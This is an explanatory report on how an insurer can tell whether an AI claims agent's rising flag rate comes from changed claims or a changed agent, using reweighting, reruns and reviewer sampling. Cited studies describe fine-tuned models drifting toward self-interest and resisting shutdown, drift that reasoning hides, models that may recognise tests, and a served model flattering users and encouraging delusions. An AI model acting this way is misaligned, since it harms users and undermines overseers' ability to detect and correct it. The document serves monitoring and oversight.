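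Reweighting fails for new kinds of case. If the insurer starts to cover home batteries, no weights can make the pilot resemble production, because no pilot claim involved a home battery. Rare cases cause a milder problem. If a type of claim made up 20 of the pilot's 20,000 claims but now makes up 10% of production, each of those 20 gets a weight of 100. By a common formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the weighted pilot then carries only as much information as about 1,850 equally weighted claims. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

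Production records also fail to separate a changed environment from a worse agent when they lack an important feature. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately left education out of a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict who had a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Much of the drop looked like a change in how people's characteristics relate to employment. When the researchers added education and trained a new model, still only on West Virginia data, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

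This is a serious weakness for a claims agent, which reads photographs and free text that a table of claim features leaves out. The insurer can use another model to turn text and images into numbers, but the choice of representation then affects the answer. Cai and colleagues tried this on satellite images, using each classifier's own internal features. For an ordinary classifier, most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in those features. A second classifier was no more accurate on the new images, but it had learned features that looked alike in old and new images, and most of its drop came from a changed relationship between the features and the right answers.

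### Attributing a rise in errors, with verified answers from both periods

If the insurer has verified answers from the pilot and from production, it can investigate why the error rate rose, which matters more than why the flag rate rose. The production answers, like those from the pilot, have to come from random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims.

Cai and colleagues' distribution shift decomposition was motivated by failures such as that of a sepsis model that did worse in US hospitals than its vendor had claimed. The method compares the two periods on the kinds of case they have in common. It uses the same sort of classifier as before. With equal numbers of claims from each period, each pilot claim gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from production, and each production claim gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the pilot. A claim that clearly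 belongs to one period therefore counts for almost nothing. With invented numbers, the insurer might find:

| Claims | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Pilot | 5% |
| Pilot, weighted towards claims common to both periods | 7% |
| Production, weighted towards claims common to both periods | 12% |
| Production | 15% |

The 2 points between the first two rows come from a larger share of claims that were already difficult in the pilot. The next 5 points come from the agent making more errors than in the pilot on claims with the same recorded features. The last 3 points come from claims that were rare or absent in the pilot.

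Knowing why accuracy fell can guide the remedy. When Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, most of its drop in accuracy on the general population came from unfamiliar cases. Collecting data on all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, more of the drop came from familiar cases that had become more common. Reweighting the existing data then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

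The decomposition assumes that the same model made the decisions in both periods. If the insurer's agent has also changed, the 5 points in the middle combine its new behaviour with any change in the right answers, and the method can't separate them. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) considers a replaced model, but part of its calculation requires running the old and new models on the same inputs to measure how far their outputs differ. The calculation gives an upper limit on the change in error, not an exact split, and assumes that the right answers have stayed the same.

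#### Attribution to causal mechanisms

Cai and colleagues' method divides the drop into three parts, which may be too coarse to act on. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it among as many causes as the analyst can specify. They first show that performance data alone can't identify the cause. When a model predicts one quantity from another, its error can rise by exactly the same amount whichever quantity causes the other, even though a different mechanism has changed. The analyst therefore has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

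The method then uses reweighting to estimate how performance would have changed if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Suppose a new mix of properties alone would raise the agent's error rate by 2 points, a new style of invoice alone by 1, and both together by 5. The mix adds 2 points if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 3 points. The new invoice style accounts for the remaining 2. This average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory.

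Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. The method found a cause the researchers had introduced, but it needed a causal graph in which every variable had been observed. An insurer is unlikely to have such a graph for photographs, invoices and policyholders' descriptions.

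#### Searching for the subgroup that got worse

SHIFT, the method introduced in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), needs no causal graph. It first tests whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, either because the subgroup's mix of cases changed or because the outcomes for similar cases did. The user chooses the minimum subgroup size and the unacceptable drop in advance. If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it checks whether a change in a few recorded variables could explain the drop.

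In one SHIFT case study, a difference in how two hospitals extracted data looked like a change in the environment. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital was 6.1% less accurate at a hospital for poorer patients than at the academic hospital where it was trained. In a subgroup containing 41.8% of the patients, the drop was 15.4%. The number of emergency visits appeared to be the main explanation for both kinds of change, but the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected for this, the drop that SHIFT had attributed to the mix of patients was no longer statistically significant.

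SHIFT needs many verified answers. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a changed mix in a subgroup 94% of the time, but changed outcomes only 56% of the time. An insurer whose reviewers check 100 claims a day would need 80 working days to collect 8,000 verified cases.

#### A stepwise diagnostic for credit models

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, arranges similar calculations into a procedure for banks. The measure of performance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic from the test described earlier, here comparing the scores of borrowers who repaid with those of borrowers who defaulted. A larger gap means that the model separates them better. If the statistic falls, the bank takes up to four steps:

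- resample the data to check that the fall is larger than chance and exceeds the bank's limit, such as 20%
- remove products that exist in only one of the periods and reweight the rest to the current mix
- reweight the older cases again so that all their features resemble the current ones
- treat whatever remains as deterioration of the model and review it

The bank stops once the remaining fall is within its limit. In one simulation, the split between two products changed from 70/30 to 30/70, and the statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Reweighting for the mix left a fall of only 1.5%, so the procedure correctly stopped. In another, the share of a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75%, and the statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the older cases by their features gave 20.7%, so the changed population explained the fall. When Wang instead made borrowers harder to separate without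 changing their features, the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted figure was 75.4%. The procedure therefore attributed nearly all of the fall to its last step.

The order of the steps is sensible, because explanations that are harmless and easy to check are tested before anyone rebuilds a model. But the evidence is a handful of simulations, most of them designed to have a single cause. The result of the last simulation also looks odd. The features had the same distribution in both periods, so a classifier trained to tell the periods apart should have had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. Wang reports 64.4% and calls this close to uninformative. The classifier may have memorised some of its training cases. An insurer can guard against this by testing the classifier on claims it has not seen.

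The name of the last step is also misleading because, as Wang acknowledges, the remaining fall may come from a changed relationship between borrowers' characteristics and repayment. A recession could cause this loss of fit without any change to the agent.

### Counterfactual model testing, with verified answers from the pilot only

None of these attribution methods can be used until current outcomes are known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* by recreating current conditions on old cases whose outcomes are already known. Their main concern is that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same shift.

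In the claims example, the agent might suddenly find fewer earlier claims from the same address. This could be because fewer people are claiming twice or because the search tool keeps timing out. Reweighting would treat either cause as a change in the claims and give more weight to pilot claims with no earlier match. If the search tool is at fault, those pilot claims are a poor comparison, because some current claims without a match are really duplicates.

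Leest and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. When the subscribers really had become less active, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. When a fault had set half of the subscribers' activity to zero, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change.

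Their solution is to handle the two causes separately:

- use the software's own records, such as whether each data lookup succeeded, to find out which faults have occurred
- introduce the same faults into the old cases, for example by deleting the same field equally often and filling it with the same default value
- reweight the old cases using only features that the faults did not affect
- run the model on the altered cases and compare its decisions with the known answers

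By repeating the test with one fault repaired, the operator can also estimate how much that repair would improve performance.

The researchers tried this on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, journey times and loans. The data came from real populations that differed between the two periods, and the researchers added faults of six kinds, including missing fields, outdated data and changed calculations. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates when the fault was missing data:

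| Method | 12 benchmark datasets | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 points | 13.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Ordinary reweighting | 2.6 points | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Recreate the faults only | 2.7 points | 12.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Recreate the faults and reweight | 1.7 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

The combined method was also the most accurate in most of the other comparisons, but assuming no change did best for the F1 score on the loan data with missing fields.

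These results depend on knowing about the faults. When four faults occurred together, the estimates improved steadily as the researchers gave the method information about more of them. Recreating even one fault gave better estimates on average than ordinary reweighting. None of the tests involved a fault that the operator had misidentified.

In a simulated 12-week deployment of the subscription model, true outcomes arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, a lookup of subscribers' profiles often failed, but repairing it would have made little difference. The method identified a more important fault, a wrongly mapped payment method. The method's main weakness showed in week 8, when it missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and it coincided with the share of subscribers who left nearly doubling. Leest and colleagues did not establish the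 cause.

The most useful step for an insurer is to record whether each tool call succeeded and how old its data was. This lets it recognise a broken search tool without waiting for verdicts. To reproduce the fault on pilot claims, the insurer must run the agent on them again, so the estimate also includes the agent's run-to-run variation.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

If the insurer is willing to assume that the agent's sensitivity and false positive rate haven't changed, it can solve the flag-rate equation for prevalence:

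prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

At a flag rate of 12%, the estimated prevalence is (0.12 − 0.042) / (0.80 − 0.042), or 10.3%. Researchers call this method *adjusted classify and count*. Counting the flags without the adjustment would have put prevalence in the pilot at 8%, when it was 5%.

Errors in the false positive rate or the sensitivity can change the prevalence estimate considerably. If the false positive rate were actually 5.2% instead of 4.2%, prevalence would be 9.1%. If sensitivity were 60%, prevalence would be 14%. On a day when the agent flagged only 3% of claims, the formula would give a negative prevalence.

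The method is designed for label shift, in which the claims within each class look the same as before, so the pilot's rates still apply. An alternative for agents with calibrated scores takes the average estimated probability that a claim deserves a flag as its first estimate of prevalence. It adjusts every claim's probability to that prevalence, averages again, and repeats until the average stops changing.

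*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* tested these methods on Amazon reviews, where the task was to estimate the share of positive ones. In one experiment, the share of positive reviews rose by about 50 percentage points between training and testing. In another, half of the reviews were positive in both periods, but the classifier had learned from reviews of electronics and now had to judge reviews of books. The average errors were:

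| Method | Only prevalence changed | Only the kind of review changed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the flags | 16.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Adjust with the equation | 8.9 points | 14.7 points |
| Adjust the probabilities repeatedly | 2.4 points | 20.0 points |

The corrections that worked well under label shift did more harm than good when the cases themselves had changed, and the paper concludes that there is no general way to tell reliably which type of shift has occurred. It also found that the equation sometimes produced very inaccurate estimates, mostly when only 2% of the training cases belonged to one class. Fraud detection could have the same problem, because bad cases can be just as rare.

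The plumbers' billing app would cause this error. The formula would give a fraud prevalence of 10.3% when the true figure is still 5%. An insurer that trusted the estimate would wrongly conclude that fraud had risen and that the agent had caught the increase.

A change in the right answers causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the insurer stops covering slow leaks, it receives 60 such claims a day, and the agent keeps recommending payment for all of them. The agent now flags only 40 of the 110 claims a day that deserve a flag, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 36%. But it still flags 80 claims a day in total, so the formula, which relies on the pilot's sensitivity, still gives a prevalence of 5% instead of the true 11%.

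Any estimate made without new verified answers depends on an assumption about what stayed the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a looser assumption than label shift, which lets only prevalence change. It lets prevalence and a few features change together, while the other features keep the same relationship to the outcome and those few features. For example, the share of customers who leave a company might rise in some states and fall in others. On datasets with natural shifts, using this assumption reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

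Even that method needs the change to leave some trace in the features, and the exclusion of slow leaks would leave none.

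## How does rerunning the same cases reveal a change in the agent?

Production records are ambiguous because the claims and the agent can change at the same time. The insurer can hold the claims constant by giving the agent the pilot's reference set again. If the agent now decides some of those claims differently, the cause must be a change in its model, prompt, tools or memory, or else chance, because a new fraud scheme or a stormy month can't have changed the claims in the set.

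The insurer should compare recommendations as well as flags. If its software has started counting requests for documents as flags, the flag rate on the reference set will rise even if every recommendation stays the same.

### The two-by-two comparison

If the insurer still has the pilot version of the agent, it can run both versions on both sets of claims:

| | Pilot claims | Current claims |
|---|---|---|
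| Pilot agent | 8% flagged | 9% flagged |
| Current agent | 11% flagged | 12% flagged |

Changing the agent raises the flag rate by 3 percentage points on either set of claims, and changing the claims raises it by 1 point with either agent. Together, the two changes account for the rise from 8% to 12%.

The estimate for the agent is more precise than the estimate for the claims, because both versions of the agent decide the same claims. The estimate for the claims compares two different sets of 1,000 claims, so its standard error is about 1.2 points, and the 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

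The effect of changing the agent can also depend on the claims. For example, the current agent might still flag 8% of the pilot claims, with the other three figures at 8%, 9% and 12% as before. This could happen if a new model misreads an invoice format that no pilot claim used. Changing the agent then adds nothing to the flag rate on the pilot claims and 3 points on the current ones. Averaging the two, as Kitagawa's method does, attributes 1.5 points to the agent and 2.5 to the claims, but hides that the new version treats only new kinds of claim differently. An insurer that reran only the pilot claims would wrongly conclude that the agent had not changed.

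Once the insurer knows that the agent has changed, it can look for the cause by restoring the old version of one component at a time. If the current agent flags 11% of the pilot claims with its new prompt and 8.5% with the old one, the prompt accounts for most of the change. Components can interact, so the insurer should also try the new prompt with the old model.

### Counting changed decisions

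Comparing the two flag rates wastes information, because the insurer knows what happened to each claim. With 1,000 reference claims, the decisions might look like this:

| | Current agent flags | Current agent doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot agent flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Pilot agent didn't flag | 50 | 870 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 70 claims on which the decision changed. If the agent is the same, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. The changes split 50 to 20, a difference of 30, with a standard error of √(50 + 20), or about 8.4. The rise of 3 points is therefore 3.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 2,000 reruns.

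If the two runs had used different claims, the rates of 8% and 11% would be only 2.3 standard errors apart. Most of the random variation in a flag rate comes from which claims are in the sample, and using the same claims in both runs removes that variation.

In total, 70 of the 1,000 decisions changed, or 7%. The insurer can compare this with how much the agent's decisions varied between runs in the pilot. In the earlier illustration, the agent had a 50% chance of flagging each of 50 borderline claims and always decided the other 950 the same way. Two runs of that agent would differ on about 25 claims, or 2.5%, so 70 changes would be far too many to put down to chance. But if two runs of an unchanged agent normally differed on 7% of claims, 70 changes would be unremarkable, and only the uneven split would suggest a real shift.

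The number of changes also matters when the flag rate stays the same. If an update flags 40 new claims and clears 40 others, the rate stays at 8% and McNemar's test detects no change in it, although 8% of decisions have changed. The drift statistic in *RADE* would reveal this because it counts changed outcomes in either direction. The statistic can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the outcome is the same. For example, a claims agent might hold the same claims as before but start giving policyholders the wrong reasons. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring answers for correctness too.

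The way an insurer selects reference claims can make an unchanged agent appear to drift. Because flags are rare, the insurer may fill half the set with claims that the agent flagged in the pilot. But some of those are borderline claims that were flagged by chance. In the same illustration, these make up 25 in every 80 flagged claims. With 500 flagged and 500 unflagged claims in the set, an unchanged agent would drop about 78 flags in the next run and add about 7, so the flag rate would fall from 50% to 43%. The insurer can avoid this by running the agent once more after choosing the claims and using that run as the baseline.

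### How small a change can a rerun detect?

A rerun that finds no change is informative only if the insurer knows how large a change it could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan tested a set of questions for this. He checked that it showed no change when nothing had changed, then applied changes of known strength.

The study used two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Thirty questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, tested whether the model declines chances to gain resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts shutdown or modification by its operator. There were also 35 clearly harmful requests. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not.

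In the null test, each model version answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected from a 5% test when nothing has changed. Between 2% and 16% of the variability came from the classifier, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

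Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On the self-interest questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because about 95% of its answers were acceptable and they varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off.

If two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on 25 of 1,000 reference claims, the standard error of the change in the flag rate is √25/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The smallest change the insurer could detect would then be about 1.4 points. If each run used a different set of 1,000 claims, it would be about 3.4 points.

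#### Drift that reasoning hides

To create changes of known strength, Kaplan trained the models further on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share that had subtly harmful answers. The table shows how far the rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
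|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 18.6 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 26.5 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 30.6 points |

At a harmful share of 75%, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers looked almost unchanged with reasoning on, and a drop of more than about 3 points was unlikely given the data. With reasoning off, the rate fell by 30 points. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the drop from 21 points to 5.

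Fewer than 2% of replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer, so the model didn't seem to be reaching bad conclusions in its reasoning and then hiding them. One possible explanation is that the medical training contained no reasoning, so it mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training a chance to take effect.

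If an insurer's agent always reasons, rerunning the cases with reasoning on is the fairest test of what policyholders experience. But operators and providers sometimes shorten the reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026, and a change that the reasoning had hidden could then appear suddenly. The insurer should therefore also rerun the reference set with reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

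In a preliminary run for the study, the average over seven tendencies fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. An average can therefore hide a large change in one category, just as the total flag rate can. The unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so the insurer should run both versions under the same conditions wherever possible.

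It is unclear how far the findings apply to claims agents, because both models are small, the questions came in chat format, and the changes were deliberate. Kaplan did not test any provider's updates, and larger models may hide drift more or less completely than these two did.

### Models that change under the same name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified almost every number as not prime. It also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

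The first version of the paper tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that such a test can't distinguish a lost ability from a new habit of guessing. By their analysis, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the behaviour had changed, but they saw no evidence of lost capability.

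The balanced set of numbers partly answers this objection, because always guessing "prime" would score only 50% on it, and the March version scored 84%. But the objection still matters when choosing reference cases, because on a set of only fraudulent claims, an agent that started flagging everything would appear to have improved.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side, so users could tell them apart. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour had reversed under an unchanged model name. They used 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which another model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas over 20 turns. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI served as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, as positive behaviour, such as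 disagreeing. In October, positive behaviour exceeded negative behaviour by a similar ratio.

ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same over those two months, so a change in the test is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The evidence is still limited because the October test had only one conversation per opening prompt. "Latest" in the name also suggests that OpenAI may replace the model at any time. An insurer should choose a dated version if the provider offers one.

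Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API, the interface that other software uses, as on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI describes the API version in its documentation as a way to evaluate the website's model. The insurer should therefore run its reference claims through the complete production agent, because sending them directly to the model may give different results.

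### Detecting a changed model from a single token

Rerunning 1,000 reference claims every day would double the number of claims the agent processes. An insurer that only wants to know whether the provider has changed the model can use much cheaper methods.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even if the model stays the same, so the method compares averages:

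- collect several replies from each of two periods
- average each token's log probability within each period
- find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences
- shuffle the replies between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much

For example, if one token's average moves from −1.2 to −1.5 and another's from −2.0 to −1.9, the average absolute change is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.2 or more, the change is significant at the 5% level.

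On open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of further training. It was less reliable at detecting training with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and therefore changes the model less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour and $146 for a test that compares longer texts.

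The researchers then spent more than four months monitoring 189 commercial endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

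*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method uses inputs for which a model's two most likely replies are almost tied. At temperature 0, an unchanged model will sometimes give one reply and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that the same reply appears every time. To find such inputs, the researchers sent random ones three times each and kept those that got different replies.

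They found at least one such input for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a 23-day trial, they detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes: the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model.

Companies that buy access through a reseller also risk the reseller substituting a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, then compares the pattern of choices with that of the official service. The test relies on differences in which options models choose most often. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It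 detected most substitutions among 16 models. For some models, though, even a minor change in settings triggered the test, and the test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from an added tool or other changes in the service.

These methods show only that something has changed, and a change too small to affect any claim can trigger them. The insurer could sensibly run one of them every day and rerun the reference set when it raises an alarm. It must still keep its own record of changes to the prompt and tools, because a check on the provider's model will miss those changes.

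### Running two versions side by side

When the insurer itself plans an update, it can compare the versions on live claims before switching. In shadow running, both versions decide every claim, but only the current version's decisions take effect. In a split test, each claim goes to one version at random. Monitoring companies now sell tools for these comparisons. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that compares versions of an agent on production traffic, so engineers don't have to rely only on prepared test cases.

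Shadow running allows a paired comparison. If the two versions differed by 50 new flags and 20 dropped ones, as in the example, a single day's 1,000 claims would show the rise at 3.6 standard errors. A split test would need almost 5,000 claims, or about five days, for the same certainty. The insurer has to make sure the shadow version can't send letters or write to the live agent's memory.

A split test can show how reviewers and policyholders respond to the new decisions, which shadow running can't. But it exposes half the policyholders to a version that nobody has checked on live claims. The insurer should therefore start with shadow running and use a split test only if the results look sound.

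### What a rerun can't reproduce

Reference claims become outdated. If the insurer starts to cover home batteries, a set from the pilot won't show whether an update has affected battery claims. The insurer can add a sample of recent claims every few months, run the current agent on them to establish a baseline, and keep the old claims for continuity. *RADE* similarly recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

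Providers also retire old models. The insurer then still has the pilot agent's recorded decisions on the pilot claims, but it can't find out how that agent would have decided the current ones. As a partial substitute, the insurer can host an open-weight model, whose version it controls, and have it decide both sets of claims. If that model also flags more of the current claims, the claims have probably changed. However, it may react to new kinds of claim differently from the retired agent.

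Live tools are harder to hold constant. A search for earlier claims from the same address will now find claims filed since the pilot. Replaying the tools' saved responses avoids this, but then the rerun tests only the model and the prompt. A new version may also make a search that has no saved response. The insurer can run the set both ways. If decisions change only with live tools, the tools or their data are the likely cause. The insurer can also run the set with a dated copy of the agent's memory and with the current one, after removing any notes about the reference claims.

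A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Two models rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Yet the most test-like questions on self-interest showed as much drift as the others. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental drift, but the study didn't examine a model that hides a change on purpose. Real pilot claims should look more natural than invented questions, and the insurer can mix them into the agent's daily queue, although old dates could still reveal that they are tests.

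### An unchanged agent can still make more errors

Suppose a rerun of the 1,000 reference claims produces 13 new flags and drops 12. The flag rate has risen by 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.5 points, so a true change of more than about 1 point in either direction is unlikely. The 25 changed decisions are also in line with how many usually differ between two runs of the unchanged agent. The insurer can be fairly confident that the agent treats these claims as it did in the pilot.

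The plumbers' billing app would give the same result. Both versions of the agent would flag 8% of the pilot claims and 12% of the current ones, and the two-by-two comparison would correctly attribute the whole increase of 4 percentage points to the claims. The figures would be the same if the gang with the recycled invoices had doubled the number of bad claims, but then nearly all the extra flags would be correct.

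A change in the right answers can be just as hard to see. After the insurer stops covering slow leaks, the reference set still lists payment as the correct decision for old slow-leak claims. An agent that keeps recommending payment will score as well as before until somebody updates those answers.

To find out whether the agent's decisions are still correct, the insurer needs people to review current claims.

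## How can reviewed cases confirm that decisions have got worse?

Reviewers' verdicts on current claims can show whether decisions have got worse when the flag rate leaves this unclear, provided that the verdicts cover random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims, as in the pilot.

### Checking the flags

If the flag rate is 12% because of more bad claims, precision is about 68%, compared with 33% if it is because of a doubled false positive rate.

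To find out which is true, the insurer has people judge 100 randomly chosen flags. If more than 50% are judged correct, that points to more bad claims, and if fewer are, it points to more false alarms. The standard error is about 5 percentage points in either case, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples would fall on the wrong side of 50% by chance. Even a sample of 25 flags would give the right answer about 19 times in 20.

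Precision can stay the same even when the agent is not working as before. In the earlier mixed explanation, with somewhat more bad claims and more false alarms, precision is 50%, as in the pilot, but the agent mistakenly flags 60 honest policyholders a day instead of 40. The insurer should therefore also calculate the number of mistaken flags by multiplying their share by the total number of flags.

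Reviewers must do more than reread the file. In the burst-pipe claim, the handler confirmed the forgery only by phoning the plumber.

### A failure that leaves the flag rate unchanged

Suppose a second gang starts forging invoices with fresh numbers, which match nothing in the insurer's records. Bad claims double to 100 a day. The agent still catches 40 of the 50 familiar ones, but it treats the new forgeries like honest claims and flags only 2 of 50. As in the earlier example of a steady flag rate, the rise in prevalence hides the fall in sensitivity:

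| | Pilot | After the new forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 42% |
| Flag rate | 8% | 8% |
| Precision | 50% | 53% |
| Bad claims among the 920 unflagged | 10 (1.1%) | 58 (6.3%) |

Reviewing flagged claims would not reveal the failure, because precision has risen slightly, and the insurer would have to review about 3,100 flags to have an 80% chance of detecting even that change. The failure shows up only in a sample of unflagged claims. In a sample of 300, reviewers should expect to find about 3 bad claims in the pilot and 19 now. If the insurer investigates whenever reviewers find 10 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about one sample in 500 and miss this failure in about one in 100.

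Lawyers use the same check, called an elusion test, when software helps them decide which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. They review a random sample of the documents they presumed irrelevant. Hunton, a law firm, describes a US case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportionate. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives the example of 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which puts the true rate between 0.06% and 0.81%.

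The insurer's smaller sample gives a wider range. Finding 3 bad claims among 300 puts the true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%, so sensitivity in the pilot could be from 60% to 95%. Finding 19 bad claims puts the rate between 3.9% and 9.7%, and sensitivity between about 32% and 54%. The sample is large enough to reveal the failure but too small to measure sensitivity precisely.

The insurer should also have a second person check some of the claims that reviewers have cleared. ACEDS imagines a search through 5 million documents in which a sample of only the unreviewed ones suggests that the lawyers found 76% of the relevant documents. When they also sample the reviewed documents, the estimate falls to roughly 40%, mainly because reviewers had wrongly rejected so many relevant ones.

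### Sampling by confidence band

Most unflagged claims are honest, so reviewers spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. The insurer can use the confidence scores to direct more reviews to doubtful claims. It sorts the unflagged claims into bands by score, reviews a random sample from each band, and weights each band's result by its share of all unflagged claims. After the new forgeries, 300 reviews might give:

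| Agent's confidence | Share of unflagged claims | Reviewed | Found bad | Contribution to miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 10% | 100 | 30 | 3.0 points |
| 80% to 95% | 30% | 100 | 9 | 2.7 points |
| Above 95% | 60% | 100 | 1 | 0.6 points |
| Total | 100% | 300 | 40 | 6.3 points |

Without the weights, the insurer would calculate a miss rate of 40/300, or 13%, which is twice the true figure. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need about 450 reviews to match that precision.

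The gain can be larger. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation of a model that searches interview notes for rare topics. Taking 60 cases from each of ten probability bands reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates by more than half.

The scores don't have to be calibrated. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, they only divide the cases into bands, and the estimate is valid because reviewers sample at random within each band. Poor scores make the estimate less precise for the same number of reviews, but they don't bias it. In theory, the insurer could make the estimate more precise by reviewing more claims from bands that are large or contain a mix of good and bad claims. But *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that working out the best allocation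 would require many labelled cases.

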